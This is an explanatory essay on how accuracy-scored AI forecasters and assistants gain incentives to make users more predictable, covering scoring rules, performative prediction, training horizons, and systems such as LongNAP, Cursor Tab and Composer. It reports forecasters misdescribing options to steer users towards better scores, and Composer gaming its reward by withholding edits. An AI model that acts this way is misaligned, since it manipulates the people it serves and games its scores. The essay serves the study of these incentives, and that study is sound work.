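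Even an honest forecaster would prefer predictable outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would match the actual chance of a run once readers had reacted to it. The expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively, so the AI scores worst with the 60 percent forecast and equally well whether it makes a run very likely or very unlikely.

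The advantage that accuracy scores give to predictable users matters more for habits than dishonest forecasting does. A lunch assistant that sends a reminder at 11:55 can correctly forecast a 95 percent chance of an order. A proper scoring rule rewards the assistant for reporting that probability truthfully, but doesn't discourage it from changing the user's behaviour.

Training a forecaster for accuracy won't necessarily produce the forecast that scores best. If the developer keeps refitting it to the behaviour its previous forecasts produced, it settles, under suitable conditions, on a forecast that matches the behaviour it produces, but refitting doesn't select that forecast for making people easier to predict. Finding the best-scoring model is usually much harder, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), because it requires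 exploring how people would respond to all the models the developer could release.

### Misdescribing the less predictable option

Assistants also advise people who are choosing between options. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that advising on a choice gives a forecaster another way to gain from dishonesty. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) retells their example with log scores, which are log losses with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

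For example, a user might want lunch to arrive before a meeting and have to choose between two restaurants. Ordering from the first (action 1) has a 50 percent chance of getting lunch there on time, and ordering from the second (action 2) has a 25 percent chance. The forecaster knows these probabilities, gives a forecast for each action, and is scored only on the forecast for the action the user takes.

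If the forecaster is honest, the user picks the first restaurant, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. Suppose the forecaster instead gives the first restaurant only a 20 percent chance of being on time, and describes the second accurately. The user now picks the second, and the expected score is

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 = -0.562$$

The forecaster has improved its log score by halving the user's chance of getting lunch on time. Boeken and colleagues find that its Brier loss also improves in the same example, falling from 0.25 to about 0.19. The lie doesn't show up in the scores, because the forecasts for the second restaurant are accurate and the false forecast for the first is never tested, as the user never orders there.

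Othman and Sandholm proved more generally that if a scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, a person who always picks the option with the best forecast can't rely on getting the best option. Hudson proposes avoiding this problem by having forecasters compete for a fixed total score.

The example makes strong assumptions. The forecaster has to know the true probabilities and how the user will choose, and the user has to believe the forecasts. A real user might remember that the first restaurant was often on time. The forecaster is also predicting deliveries, whereas the claim about habits concerns predictions of what the user does. The example still shows how a forecaster could steer someone into the kind of repetition that habits grow from, since a user who hears the same forecasts every day will keep ordering from the second restaurant. But steering the user improves the forecaster's score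 on the first day, long before any habit exists.

### Splitting the error when a platform changes behaviour

Shmueli and Tafti consider a platform that forecasts people's behaviour and then changes that behaviour to match. In their fictitious scenario, a ride-sharing company wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how risky its drivers are, measured by how much they use the app while driving. The company forecasts usage a week ahead for each driver in a *showcase sample* and can give the insurer these forecasts immediately. During the week, it varies the number, type and delivery of notifications to move each driver's usage towards the forecast. The insurer then compares the forecasts with what the drivers did and decides whether to buy.

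The company could automate this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The software would be rewarded for narrowing the gap between each driver's behaviour and the forecast. Drivers with a high forecast would become more dangerous, which is the opposite of what an insurer wants.

To see where the improvement comes from, take people with the same profile x, meaning everything the model knows about them. Let f(x) be their average behaviour when left alone and f_do(x) their average behaviour under the platform's influence. The forecast is f̂(x), and E[f̂(x)] is the average forecast over all the models that different samples of training data might have produced. If ỹ is what a person does under the platform's influence, the forecast's error has four parts:

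$$\tilde y-\hat f = \underbrace{(\tilde y-f_{do})}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(f_{do}-f)}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{(f-E[\hat f])}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(E[\hat f]-\hat f)}_{\text{model variation}}$$

The effect and the bias are fixed numbers for a given profile. The noise and the model variation each average zero and are independent of each other, so when we square the error and take its average, the products involving them disappear. What remains is

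$$E\big[(\tilde y-\hat f)^2\big] = \tilde\sigma^2 + (\text{effect}+\text{bias})^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

The noise variance σ̃² is how much behaviour varies, under the platform's influence, among people or occasions for which the model has the same inputs. The middle term compares how far the platform moves average behaviour with the model's bias, which is the truth minus the average forecast. The last term, the model variance, is how much the forecast depends on which training data the developer had.

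Suppose a lunch assistant forecasts what time its user will order. Left alone, the user orders at 12:20 on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The assistant's forecasts average 12:10, so the bias is 10 minutes, and they have a standard deviation of 2 minutes across training samples. The expected squared errors, in square minutes, are:

| What the assistant does | Noise variance | (Effect + bias)² | Model variance | Total |
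|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | 225 | 100 | 4 | 329 |
| Sends reminders that move the average order to 12:10 | 225 | 0 | 4 | 229 |
| Builds a habit of ordering around 12:20 | 25 | 100 | 4 | 129 |
| Builds a habit of ordering around 12:10 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 29 |

The last two rows assume that the habit cuts the standard deviation to 5 minutes. A habit's distinctive effect is to shrink the noise variance, because the user orders at much the same time whether or not they are hungry or busy. This happens only if the cue is regular or the assistant can observe it. The user's average order time may also shift as the habit forms, which helps if it moves towards the forecast. Moving it 20 minutes earlier, to noon, would not help, because the forecasts would then be 10 minutes late instead of 10 minutes early.

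As a predictive model improves, its bias and variance shrink, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Shmueli and Tafti point out that when a model has no bias, shifting users' average behaviour in either direction can only add error, so the platform can improve accuracy only by making their behaviour less variable. A platform with a very good model would therefore gain more from building habits than from one-off pushes, although it would also have less error left to remove.

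In the derivation, the effect is the same whichever model training produces. In the scenario, however, the company pushes drivers towards the forecasts of the particular model it has. If it could move every driver exactly to the forecast, no error would remain, but the formula would still include the model variance. The formula can therefore understate what the company stands to gain.

The formula also applies only to quantities such as times or usage rates, and Shmueli and Tafti leave yes-or-no behaviour to future work. Boeken and colleagues' split of Brier loss into divergence and entropy partly fills the gap. If someone orders with probability p, the noise variance is p(1 − p), so an assistant can reduce it only by changing how often the person orders in the circumstances it can see. A habit can make someone order at a steadier time without making them order more, but it can make whether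 they order easier to predict without adding orders only if it concentrates the orders on particular days.

Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence about what platforms do. They list companies that use reinforcement learning to influence users, including Facebook for notifications and LinkedIn for placing advertisements. These examples show that companies use the technique, but the rewards Shmueli and Tafti mention are things like clicks, not accurate forecasts.

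A week is also too short to build most habits, so the company in the scenario would probably rely on notifications whose effect ends with the demonstration. It would then be selling accuracy that the insurer couldn't reproduce with other drivers, and an ordinary A/B test would be unlikely to reveal this. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar worst case in general terms, in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. An assistant that forecasts the same user for years has a stronger incentive to cause a lasting change, because the change will keep making its forecasts more accurate.

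### Which scores carry the incentive

Predictive accuracy can be measured with many scores, and not all of them favour predictable users. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) makes the related point that when predictions shape outcomes, the choice of loss can also determine which outcomes are encouraged. The table shows what happens to each score when a user goes from ordering on 60 percent of days to ordering on 95 percent, with no pattern the assistant could learn. In each case, the assistant makes the forecast that scores best, and the forecast doesn't affect the user.

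| Score | 60% of days | 95% of days | Does the assistant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.673 | 0.199 | Yes |
| Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.0475 | Yes |
| Absolute loss | 0.40 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Share of forecasts correct | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| AUC for this user | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Improvement in Brier loss over the user's current average | 0 | 0 | No |
| Divergence | 0 | 0 | No |

Absolute loss is the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, and it isn't a proper scoring rule. For the user who orders on 60 percent of days, an honest forecast of 60 percent has an average loss of 0.48, while a forecast of 100 percent has an average loss of only 0.40. Scoring an assistant this way rewards it for overstating its confidence as well as for favouring regular users.

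Log loss gives an assistant more reason to make an already regular user even more regular than Brier loss or the share of correct forecasts does. Under log loss, raising how often a user makes the same choice from 95 to 99 percent achieves 21 percent of the total gain from making a 50/50 user perfectly predictable. The same change achieves 15 percent of the total gain under Brier loss and 8 percent if the score is the share of correct forecasts.

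AUC, the ranking measure from the gym study, does rise when a user's orders follow a pattern. If someone who orders on 40 percent of days at random starts ordering every Monday and Wednesday instead, AUC for that user can rise from 0.5 to 1. The effect also depends on whether the developer calculates AUC separately for each user. Suppose two users each order on half of all days at random, and the assistant steers one to 95 percent and the other to 5 percent. AUC for each user stays at 0.5, but AUC for their pooled days rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because knowing which user it is now helps predict whether there will be an order.

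Scoring the assistant against a baseline removes the incentive to make users predictable only if the baseline's score also improves when they become more predictable. Suppose the baseline forecasts the user's average rate of ordering. If the developer keeps that average up to date, the baseline's Brier loss falls to 0.0475 along with the assistant's, and the assistant gains nothing. If the baseline still uses the old rate of 60 percent when the user now orders 95 percent of the time, its loss is 0.35² + 0.0475 = 0.17, and the assistant gets credit for the difference.

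The assistant's incentive to steer users also depends on how its error rate is compared with that of a simple rule, such as "the same as yesterday". For a user who orders on a random 60 percent of days, the rule is wrong on 48 percent of days and the assistant on 40 percent. If the user orders on 95 percent of days instead, the rule is wrong on 9.5 percent and the assistant on 5 percent. The assistant's lead shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4.5, so a developer who rewards the difference gives it a reason not to steer the user towards the higher rate. But the assistant goes from making 17 percent fewer errors than the rule to making 47 percent fewer, so a developer who rewards the proportional reduction gives it a reason to steer.

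Scoring an assistant against an up-to-date baseline still gives it an incentive to create patterns in the user's behaviour that the baseline can't detect. If the user starts ordering on exactly the days when the calendar shows a morning meeting, an assistant that reads the calendar will be right every time, while a baseline that uses only the user's average ordering rate will not.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the divergence alone, which would give every perfect forecaster the same score however predictable its user was. The developer can't observe the true probability, so they estimate the divergence from repeated forecasts made in the same conditions. If the assistant forecasts f on n such days and the user orders on a share p̂ of them, the estimate for Brier loss is

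$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The subtraction corrects for luck, because even a forecast that is right will differ somewhat from the share of days with an order. The estimate is correct on average with as few as two days, but very noisy with so few.

This score removes the reward for an easier user, but it can also remove the reward for learning more about the user. Suppose a user orders only on Mondays and Wednesdays. If the developer groups all working days together, an assistant that forecasts 40 percent every day has an expected divergence of zero. An assistant that has worked out which days the user orders also has an expected divergence of zero if the developer scores each day of the week separately. The developer would have to decide in advance which distinctions the assistant must make, whereas ordinary Brier loss rewards the assistant for finding them.

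## Which training methods would learn to change the user

A score that favours predictable users changes an assistant only through the process that trains it or chooses between its versions. If two companies both score their lunch assistants by log loss, but one trains on old records and the other keeps whichever version scores best with live users, the assistants could end up treating users differently.

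*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, which here are its users' behaviour. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The paper calls it a form of cheating when the developer wanted better predictions and the system raised its score by changing its users.

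In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Machine learning developers already rely on hiding incentives. A model would score best by memorizing the answers to its final test, so developers keep those answers out of its training data.

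The lunch assistant has an incentive to build a habit whenever a more regular user would lower its loss over the year. Training that only corrects each day's forecast against that day's order usually doesn't reward the assistant for making the user more regular. Choosing between two versions after three months of live use may reward it. Even then, the assistant may never learn to build the habit, because a change in one user's regularity is hard to distinguish from everything else that affects the score.

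### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

A company that retrains its model on the behaviour that followed the last release might seem bound to end up with the best-scoring model. Research on performative prediction shows why it often won't. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the behaviour that this model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when every model faces the behaviour that it would itself produce. In the notation used earlier for steering and learning,

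$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{PS})) \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

where arg min picks out the model θ that makes the expression smallest. In the formula for stability, people's behaviour stays fixed while the developer compares models, so no model can gain by steering. In the formula for optimality, behaviour changes with the model, and a model that steers people well can win. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces, but there is no such simple check for an optimal one.

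In the earlier example, the user's chance of ordering moves half a point for every point the forecast moves. The stable forecast is the honest one, 60 percent, and the optimal forecast is 100 percent. If the developer starts with the optimal forecast, the user orders on 80 percent of days, so the developer refits the forecast to 80 percent. The user then orders on 70 percent of days, the next refit lowers the forecast to 70 percent, and the one after that lowers it to 65. Further refits bring it to 60 percent. Each refit corrects a real error, but together they raise the Brier loss from 0.20 to 0.24.

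*Performative Prediction* proves that, for losses with certain smoothness and curvature properties, all stable and optimal models lie close together, so a developer who retrains to a stable model has nearly minimized the error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can also be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that aim for the optimum directly. A developer who adopted such an algorithm to improve accuracy would also be adopting one that can reduce its error by steering users.

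Retraining can still make people more predictable by accident. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of 60 percent produces a 60 percent chance of a run, but near that level each extra point in the forecast raises the chance by about 1.2 points. Repeated refitting therefore moves a forecast that starts at 65 percent towards 90 percent, and one that starts at 55 percent towards 10 percent. The Brier loss is 0.09 at 90 or 10 percent, compared with 0.24 at 60 percent. This happens because readers' reactions amplify the forecast and refitting follows them, even though the developer never selected for an easier outcome. If a lunch user only half follows the forecast, refitting instead brings it back to 60 percent.

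These examples leave out memory. In the basic theory, people respond to each new model as if it were the first. Habits depend on past behaviour, so they need the "stateful" version that Rodemann and colleagues use, in which tomorrow's behaviour depends on today's behaviour as well as on the model. Retrained models could then pick up a habit as it forms. For example, a user might go along with the forecast for some weeks until noon itself prompts them to order, and the retrained model would then predict the order with more confidence.

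### What each kind of training gives credit for

An assistant trained on a fixed log of last year's lunches has no incentive during training to influence anyone if the log contains only users' behaviour. If the log also includes the assistant's actions and how users behaved in the following months, a developer can use it to learn which actions change people. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) did this at Spotify, using historical data to learn which podcast recommendations lead to months of listening.

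Training on live users is harder to classify because its effect depends largely on how the learner calculates its corrections. Treutlein and Hudson compare the main methods in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In ordinary online gradient descent, the learner makes a forecast, sees the outcome and shifts the forecast in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If it forecast 80 percent and the user ordered, it raises the forecast slightly, treating the order as given and ignoring any part the forecast played in causing it. The corrections cancel out on average only where the forecast matches the behaviour it produces, so under suitable conditions this learner settles on a stable forecast.

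A policy-gradient method varies its forecasts at random and makes the ones that scored well more likely, whatever the reason for their score. With the half-swayed user, forecasts near 100 percent have the lowest average loss, so the learner moves towards them. Q-learning leads to the same result, because it keeps a running average of each forecast's score and picks the forecast with the best one.

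Both of these trial-and-error learners can be *myopic*, meaning that training counts only the result of the current step. A myopic learner can still learn to influence today's order if the user sees the forecast or reminder before deciding. But its training doesn't reward it for giving up some accuracy today to make the user's orders more regular next month. Long-horizon reinforcement learning does, because it adds later rewards to today's, usually multiplying each by a discount factor for every step of delay.

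Finally, a company may run an *outer loop*, any process that selects among trained systems by their results over time. One example is a product test that compares two versions on live users. Treutlein and Hudson mention another, a search over training settings that ranks them by the loss accumulated over a whole episode. Such a search would favour learning algorithms that exploit their influence on the outcome, even if each forecast came from a method that ignores that influence.

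| Process | Credit for steering today's order | Credit for a more regular user later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed logs of behaviour alone | No | No |
| Repeated retraining | No | No |
| Online gradient descent on each forecast's loss | No | No |
| Trial and error with today's reward only | Yes | No |
| Long-horizon reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, within its horizon |
| Outer loop | Yes | Yes, if each version keeps its users |

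Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes even if no training gradient passes through the effects of its predictions. The model may search over possible forecasts, by design or because it learned to, and choose between them by their expected score. Selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or economic competition, may act on it. It may have learned only from historical data and then generalize badly when it knows it can affect the outcome. Finally, developers may come to build powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradient updates.

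Selection is the outer loop in the table. The table doesn't cover search or generalization, because a model that plans towards a good score could look further ahead than its training did. An assistant trained only on old logs might then steer its users from its first day of use. This would require the model to have adopted accuracy as its own goal, which is a much stronger assumption than that the training process rewards steering.

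### Krueger and colleagues' experiments

Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit tests" to find out when a learner that is supposed to minimize only its current error starts accepting more error now to make later predictions easier. In one, the learner forecasts two numbers at every step. Both average zero, so forecasting zero for each gives the lowest squared error on that step. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. This exaggerated forecast adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. A learner that exaggerates in this way fails the test.

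The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, with the learner playing against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −½ point per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. A truly myopic learner should still defect, so cooperation counts as failure here because it means the learner has learned to give up immediate reward for a larger reward later.

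Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, even though the rewards had not changed. Large populations made it more likely that a few learners would cooperate by chance, and population-based training then copied them.

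Some learners failed even when the outer loop compared them after every single step, so looking ahead can't explain those failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was picking up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so it tends to find itself in the higher-reward situation. In a control experiment that supports this, 10 of 30 Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating, even though they had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards. This happened only when the learner started with one invented memory of defection and a cooperative opening move. Without that contrived start, it always came to defect.

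Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant on yesterday's accuracy alone, after each has served its own fixed group of users for four months. A version that has made its users' habits more regular will score higher. How long a version spends with its users before the comparison can therefore matter more than the period over which the company measures accuracy.

The third experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation drew a user, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the user clicked on something. Showing an article always increased that user type's interest in similar ones. Users also became more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict the clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each,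 both with and without population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps.

Selection raised accuracy faster than ordinary learning did. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed who used the service faster, typically leaving a single user type after a few hundred steps. These larger shifts appeared only among learners that were more than about 60 percent accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with smaller shifts than ordinary learning. Weak predictors apparently can't learn to respond to the incentive, which suggests that we can infer little about good forecasters from poor ones.

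Krueger and colleagues wrote the influence on users into their simulation. The experiment therefore shows that selection for accuracy can make more use of existing influence, not that real recommenders have such influence. The result also held only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. In the main runs, the rate for the mix was ten times the rate for interests, though Krueger and colleagues warn that the two aren't directly comparable. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from losing unpredictable users. The simulated users had no contexts or routines, so none of them could form a habit.

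### Training a model to predict phone use

LongNAP, the next-action predictor from Shaikh and colleagues (March 2026), is an example of a modern assistant trained with an accuracy reward. Its data came from 20 people's phones between 16 March and 12 April 2021. An AI model turned 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. LongNAP reads the last 16 actions, writes out some reasoning, searches its memory for relevant past reasoning and predicts the next eight actions, or about two minutes of phone use.

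Another language model then compares the prediction with what the person did and scores it from 0 to 1, and this score serves as the reward. LongNAP makes four attempts at each prediction, and a policy-gradient method makes the better ones more likely. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week, the average score was 0.38. The best alternative, a larger commercial model given examples from the person's past, scored 0.27. Of LongNAP's predictions, 17.1 percent scored at least 0.5, meaning that they got most of the actions right but might miss details or the order. Among its most confident predictions, 26 percent scored that high.

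The scores also show an incentive to make users more predictable. They ranged from 0.30 for the least predictable person to 0.46 for the two most predictable, one of whom used the phone almost entirely to fill in surveys. Training raised the average score by about 0.18, from the 0.20 that the underlying model achieved when given examples from the person's past. If a developer could make the least predictable person as regular as the survey-taker, that person's score could rise by almost as much, 0.16, without any improvement in forecasting.

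LongNAP couldn't have learned to change users, because the phone use in its logs took place years before the model made its first prediction. Its policy-gradient method is the kind that would learn to do this if the model's predictions could affect the people it was predicting.

Shaikh and colleagues have also released a live version, powerNAP, which keeps training on a person's new actions and never resets its memory. If it only observes the user's actions, it has no more influence than LongNAP. It gains influence if the user sees its predictions or if SleepWalk, the demonstration assistant, carries them out. Seeing a prediction that they will open the delivery app may prompt the user to open it, and the training would strengthen predictions that people tend to follow. If SleepWalk opens the app itself and the recorder logs this as the user's action, SleepWalk has made the prediction come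 true.

Even then, each reward would cover only the next eight actions. LongNAP could learn to suggest things that people do within two minutes, but it would not be rewarded for a routine that formed over the next two months. Shaikh and colleagues worry about a more immediate effect, that a model trained to do what a user would do next may help someone who procrastinates keep procrastinating.

### Systems that already train on live users

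Cursor, a company that makes programming software, applies a similar reward to live users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it by policy gradient on more than 400 million requests a day, with a new version reaching users every 1.5 to 2 hours. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

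$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion whenever p is above 25 percent. Acceptance mixes the two objectives, because an accepted suggestion is both a correct prediction and a use of the product. A programmer who accepts 95 percent of suggestions is worth 0.70 per suggestion, and one who accepts 60 percent is worth 0.35. An incentive to have users who press the key readily is therefore present.

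The published results suggest that Tab instead improved mostly by withholding suggestions that would have failed. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Tab also gets its reward as soon as the programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. If programmers came to accept suggestions from habit over several weeks, versions released much later would benefit, but training would give no extra credit to the suggestions that started the habit.

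Cursor has extended the method to Composer, a model that edits code on request, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is rewarded based on users' responses and the edits it makes, not for predicting people, but it shows how readily live training finds strategies that nobody intended. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the team changed the reward. Composer learned this strategy because the reward came within an hour or so, whereas the reward for cultivating a habit would take far longer to arrive.

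### How far ahead the training must look

Suppose an assistant could turn a user who has a 50 percent chance of ordering lunch each day into one who has a 95 percent chance. The best possible log loss would fall from 0.6931 to 0.1985 nats a day (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), a drop of 0.495. Suppose also that building the habit takes 66 days, the median in Lally's study, and that on each of those days the assistant's loss is 0.1 nats higher than if it had left the user alone, perhaps because it often mispredicts how the user will respond to its prompts.

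The assistant loses 6.6 nats in total over the 66 days. It then gains 0.495 nats a day, so it needs another 13.3 days to make up the loss. Building the habit therefore improves its total score only if the developer scores the same assistant on the same user for about 80 days or more.

With discounting, a reward that arrives t days from now counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is the daily discount factor. The habit pays if its discounted savings exceed its discounted costs:

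$$0.495\,\frac{\gamma^{66}}{1-\gamma} > 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^{66}}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma^{66} > \frac{0.1}{0.595} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma > 0.973$$

A common summary of how far such a learner looks ahead is its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which here is about 38 days. This is less than 80 because discounting never cuts off the future entirely, so savings on all the later days still add up. With the same daily cost and saving, habits that take other lengths of time to build need these horizons:

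| Days to build the habit | Days of scoring needed | Daily discount factor | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (Lally's fastest volunteer) | 22 | 0.906 | 11 days |
| 66 (Lally's median) | 80 | 0.973 | 38 days |
| 180 (about the average for gym visits) | 217 | 0.990 | 101 days |

The results depend heavily on the assumed increase in prediction loss while the habit forms. If that increase were only 0.01 nats a day over the 66 days, an effective horizon of 17 days would be enough. The example also assumes that the whole benefit arrives on day 67. It would actually arrive gradually, which shortens the horizon needed, and it might end when the user changed offices, which lengthens it.

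Most real training uses much shorter horizons than these. Tab's reward is immediate, LongNAP's covers two minutes and Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. Maystre and colleagues write that recommendation algorithms are almost always trained on short-term measures. Among the exceptions they cite, one system optimizes a single viewing session. Two others use discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation, for effective horizons of about two and ten recommendations. More recent work, such as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), still uses the session as its unit.

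Spotify's podcast recommender is the clear exception. Maystre and colleagues designed it around "item-level listening habits", meaning returning to the same show repeatedly over 60 days. In one A/B test, it increased listening time from recommendations by 81 percent. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), which addresses the same problem, defines the reward as the number of days a person listens to a show in the 59 days after first trying it. With the invented numbers, a 60-day window would justify building any habit that takes up to about 50 days to form.

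Spotify's system is rewarded for engagement, though, so it gets more reward from a person who listens on 50 unpredictable days than from one who listens every Monday. Its designers also assumed that recommendations work by starting habits, and built in separate models of how likely a person is to stick with each show, so the system did not discover habits by itself. A single recommendation is such a small part of someone's two months with the app that its effect is lost in the noise. In illustrative experiments, the built-in assumption cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with more generic methods. An assistant rewarded for long-term predictive accuracy would face the same noise, so it might never discover the incentive to build habits unless its designers steered it toward doing so.

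Product tests can measure later effects without tracing credit to single actions, because they compare whole versions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains how a change in users can be mistaken for an improvement in the model when language models are tested. A model can raise its average score by suggesting easier follow-up tasks, or by responding in ways that make users less likely to attempt hard ones. If it succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones, moving users from an even mix to 80 percent easy tasks raises its average from 70 to 82 percent. The paper also gives a legitimate reason to run longer tests, since users need time to discover what a new model can do. But a longer test also leaves more time for habits to form and count in a version's favour.

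A test could therefore reward a 66-day habit if it kept each user on the same version for about 80 days and chose the winner by total accuracy. If it measured accuracy only at the end, a little over 66 days would be enough, because accuracy lost while the habit formed would no longer count. Cursor replaces versions every few hours, so the benefit passes to the next version, whatever the last one did. Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, context swapping, relies on a similar effect. Competition between companies covers the longest period, years, but it compares few products and rewards many things besides accuracy. Of the live systems described above, only Spotify's covers a long enough period to reward a habit that takes weeks to form, and it doesn't optimize for accuracy.

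The training horizon matters only if building the habit makes forecasts less accurate at first. The 11:55 reminder makes the forecast more accurate on the day the assistant sends it, so a myopic learner that works by trial and error would keep sending it. The user would then order at the same time and place on most days, and a habit could form even though training rewarded each reminder only for its effect on that day's forecast.

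## Making users predictable without building a habit

If the 11:55 reminder makes the forecast more accurate on its first day, the assistant may have little left to gain from a habit. It could also improve the forecast quickly by suggesting a meal, placing the order unless the user cancels, hiding most of the restaurants, taking over the ordering, or driving away the users it can't predict. None of these methods requires the user to learn anything, and most stop working when someone switches the assistant off.

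### Suggestions that people accept

A phone keyboard shows its predictions of the next word to the person typing, so the predictions can influence what that person writes. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) measured this effect in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* by asking 109 people to write captions for twelve photographs each. The keyboard always offered three words for four of the captions and never offered any for another four. For the other four, it offered words only when its language model was confident, with the threshold set so that they would appear about half the time. A word counted as predictable if it was among the model's top three guesses before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard showed those guesses.

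| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Average share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 55% |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 57% |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 61% |

The same model made all the guesses and did not learn along the way. Its error fell from 45 to 39 percent only because seeing its guesses steered what people wrote.

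Most of the difference came from words that people left out. Captions written with constant suggestions had about one fewer unpredictable word, while the small rise in predictable words could have been chance. Arnold and colleagues conjecture that someone about to type "green tennis court" sees the suggestion "tennis" and skips "green". In an exploratory count, there were about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption, which fits this conjecture.

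People preferred the keyboard that made their writing more predictable. When asked which design helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they picked constant suggestions 206 times and no suggestions 20 times. They also left fewer typing errors when they had suggestions. A company that cared only about customer satisfaction would therefore leave the suggestions on, and its users' writing would become more predictable even though no one had optimized for predictive accuracy.

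The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary typing. Captions are an unusual kind of writing, and the software had urged 48 participants who ignored the suggestions during practice to try them again. The experiment also does not show whether people keep writing more plainly once the suggestions disappear. Some participants wrote without suggestions after writing with them, but the analysis did not include order as a variable. However, the effect appeared within four captions, whereas the fastest of Lally's volunteers took 18 days to form a habit.

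Accuracy pressure can favour more or fewer suggestions, depending on what the developer scores. A keyboard scored on every word the user types scores highest when it always shows its guesses. If only the displayed suggestions are scored, it can raise its score by withholding doubtful ones, as Cursor's Tab model did.

Shmueli and Tafti warn that changing people's behaviour can make them more alike as well as more predictable. Suggestions from one shared model nudge everyone towards the same words, which makes all of them easier for that model to predict. If a separate model is trained for each person, similarity itself doesn't improve the predictions, because an eccentric but consistent writer would be just as predictable.

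### Defaults, shorter menus and standing orders

A default is the option that takes effect if the user does nothing. Suppose the noon order goes through unless the user cancels it. The user looks at the screen on only a quarter of working days and lets the order stand on 60 percent of those days. The order then goes through on 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90 percent of working days.

This is the formula used earlier for the effect of a habit, with inattention in place of automaticity. The default works from the first day, whereas a habit takes weeks to form. The default's effect also ends as soon as it is removed, because the user again has to decide every day and goes back to ordering on 60 percent of days. The opposite default would make predictions nearly as accurate. If no lunch comes unless the user asks for it, the user orders on 0.25 × 0.6 = 15 percent of days, and a forecast of no order is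 right on the other 85 percent.

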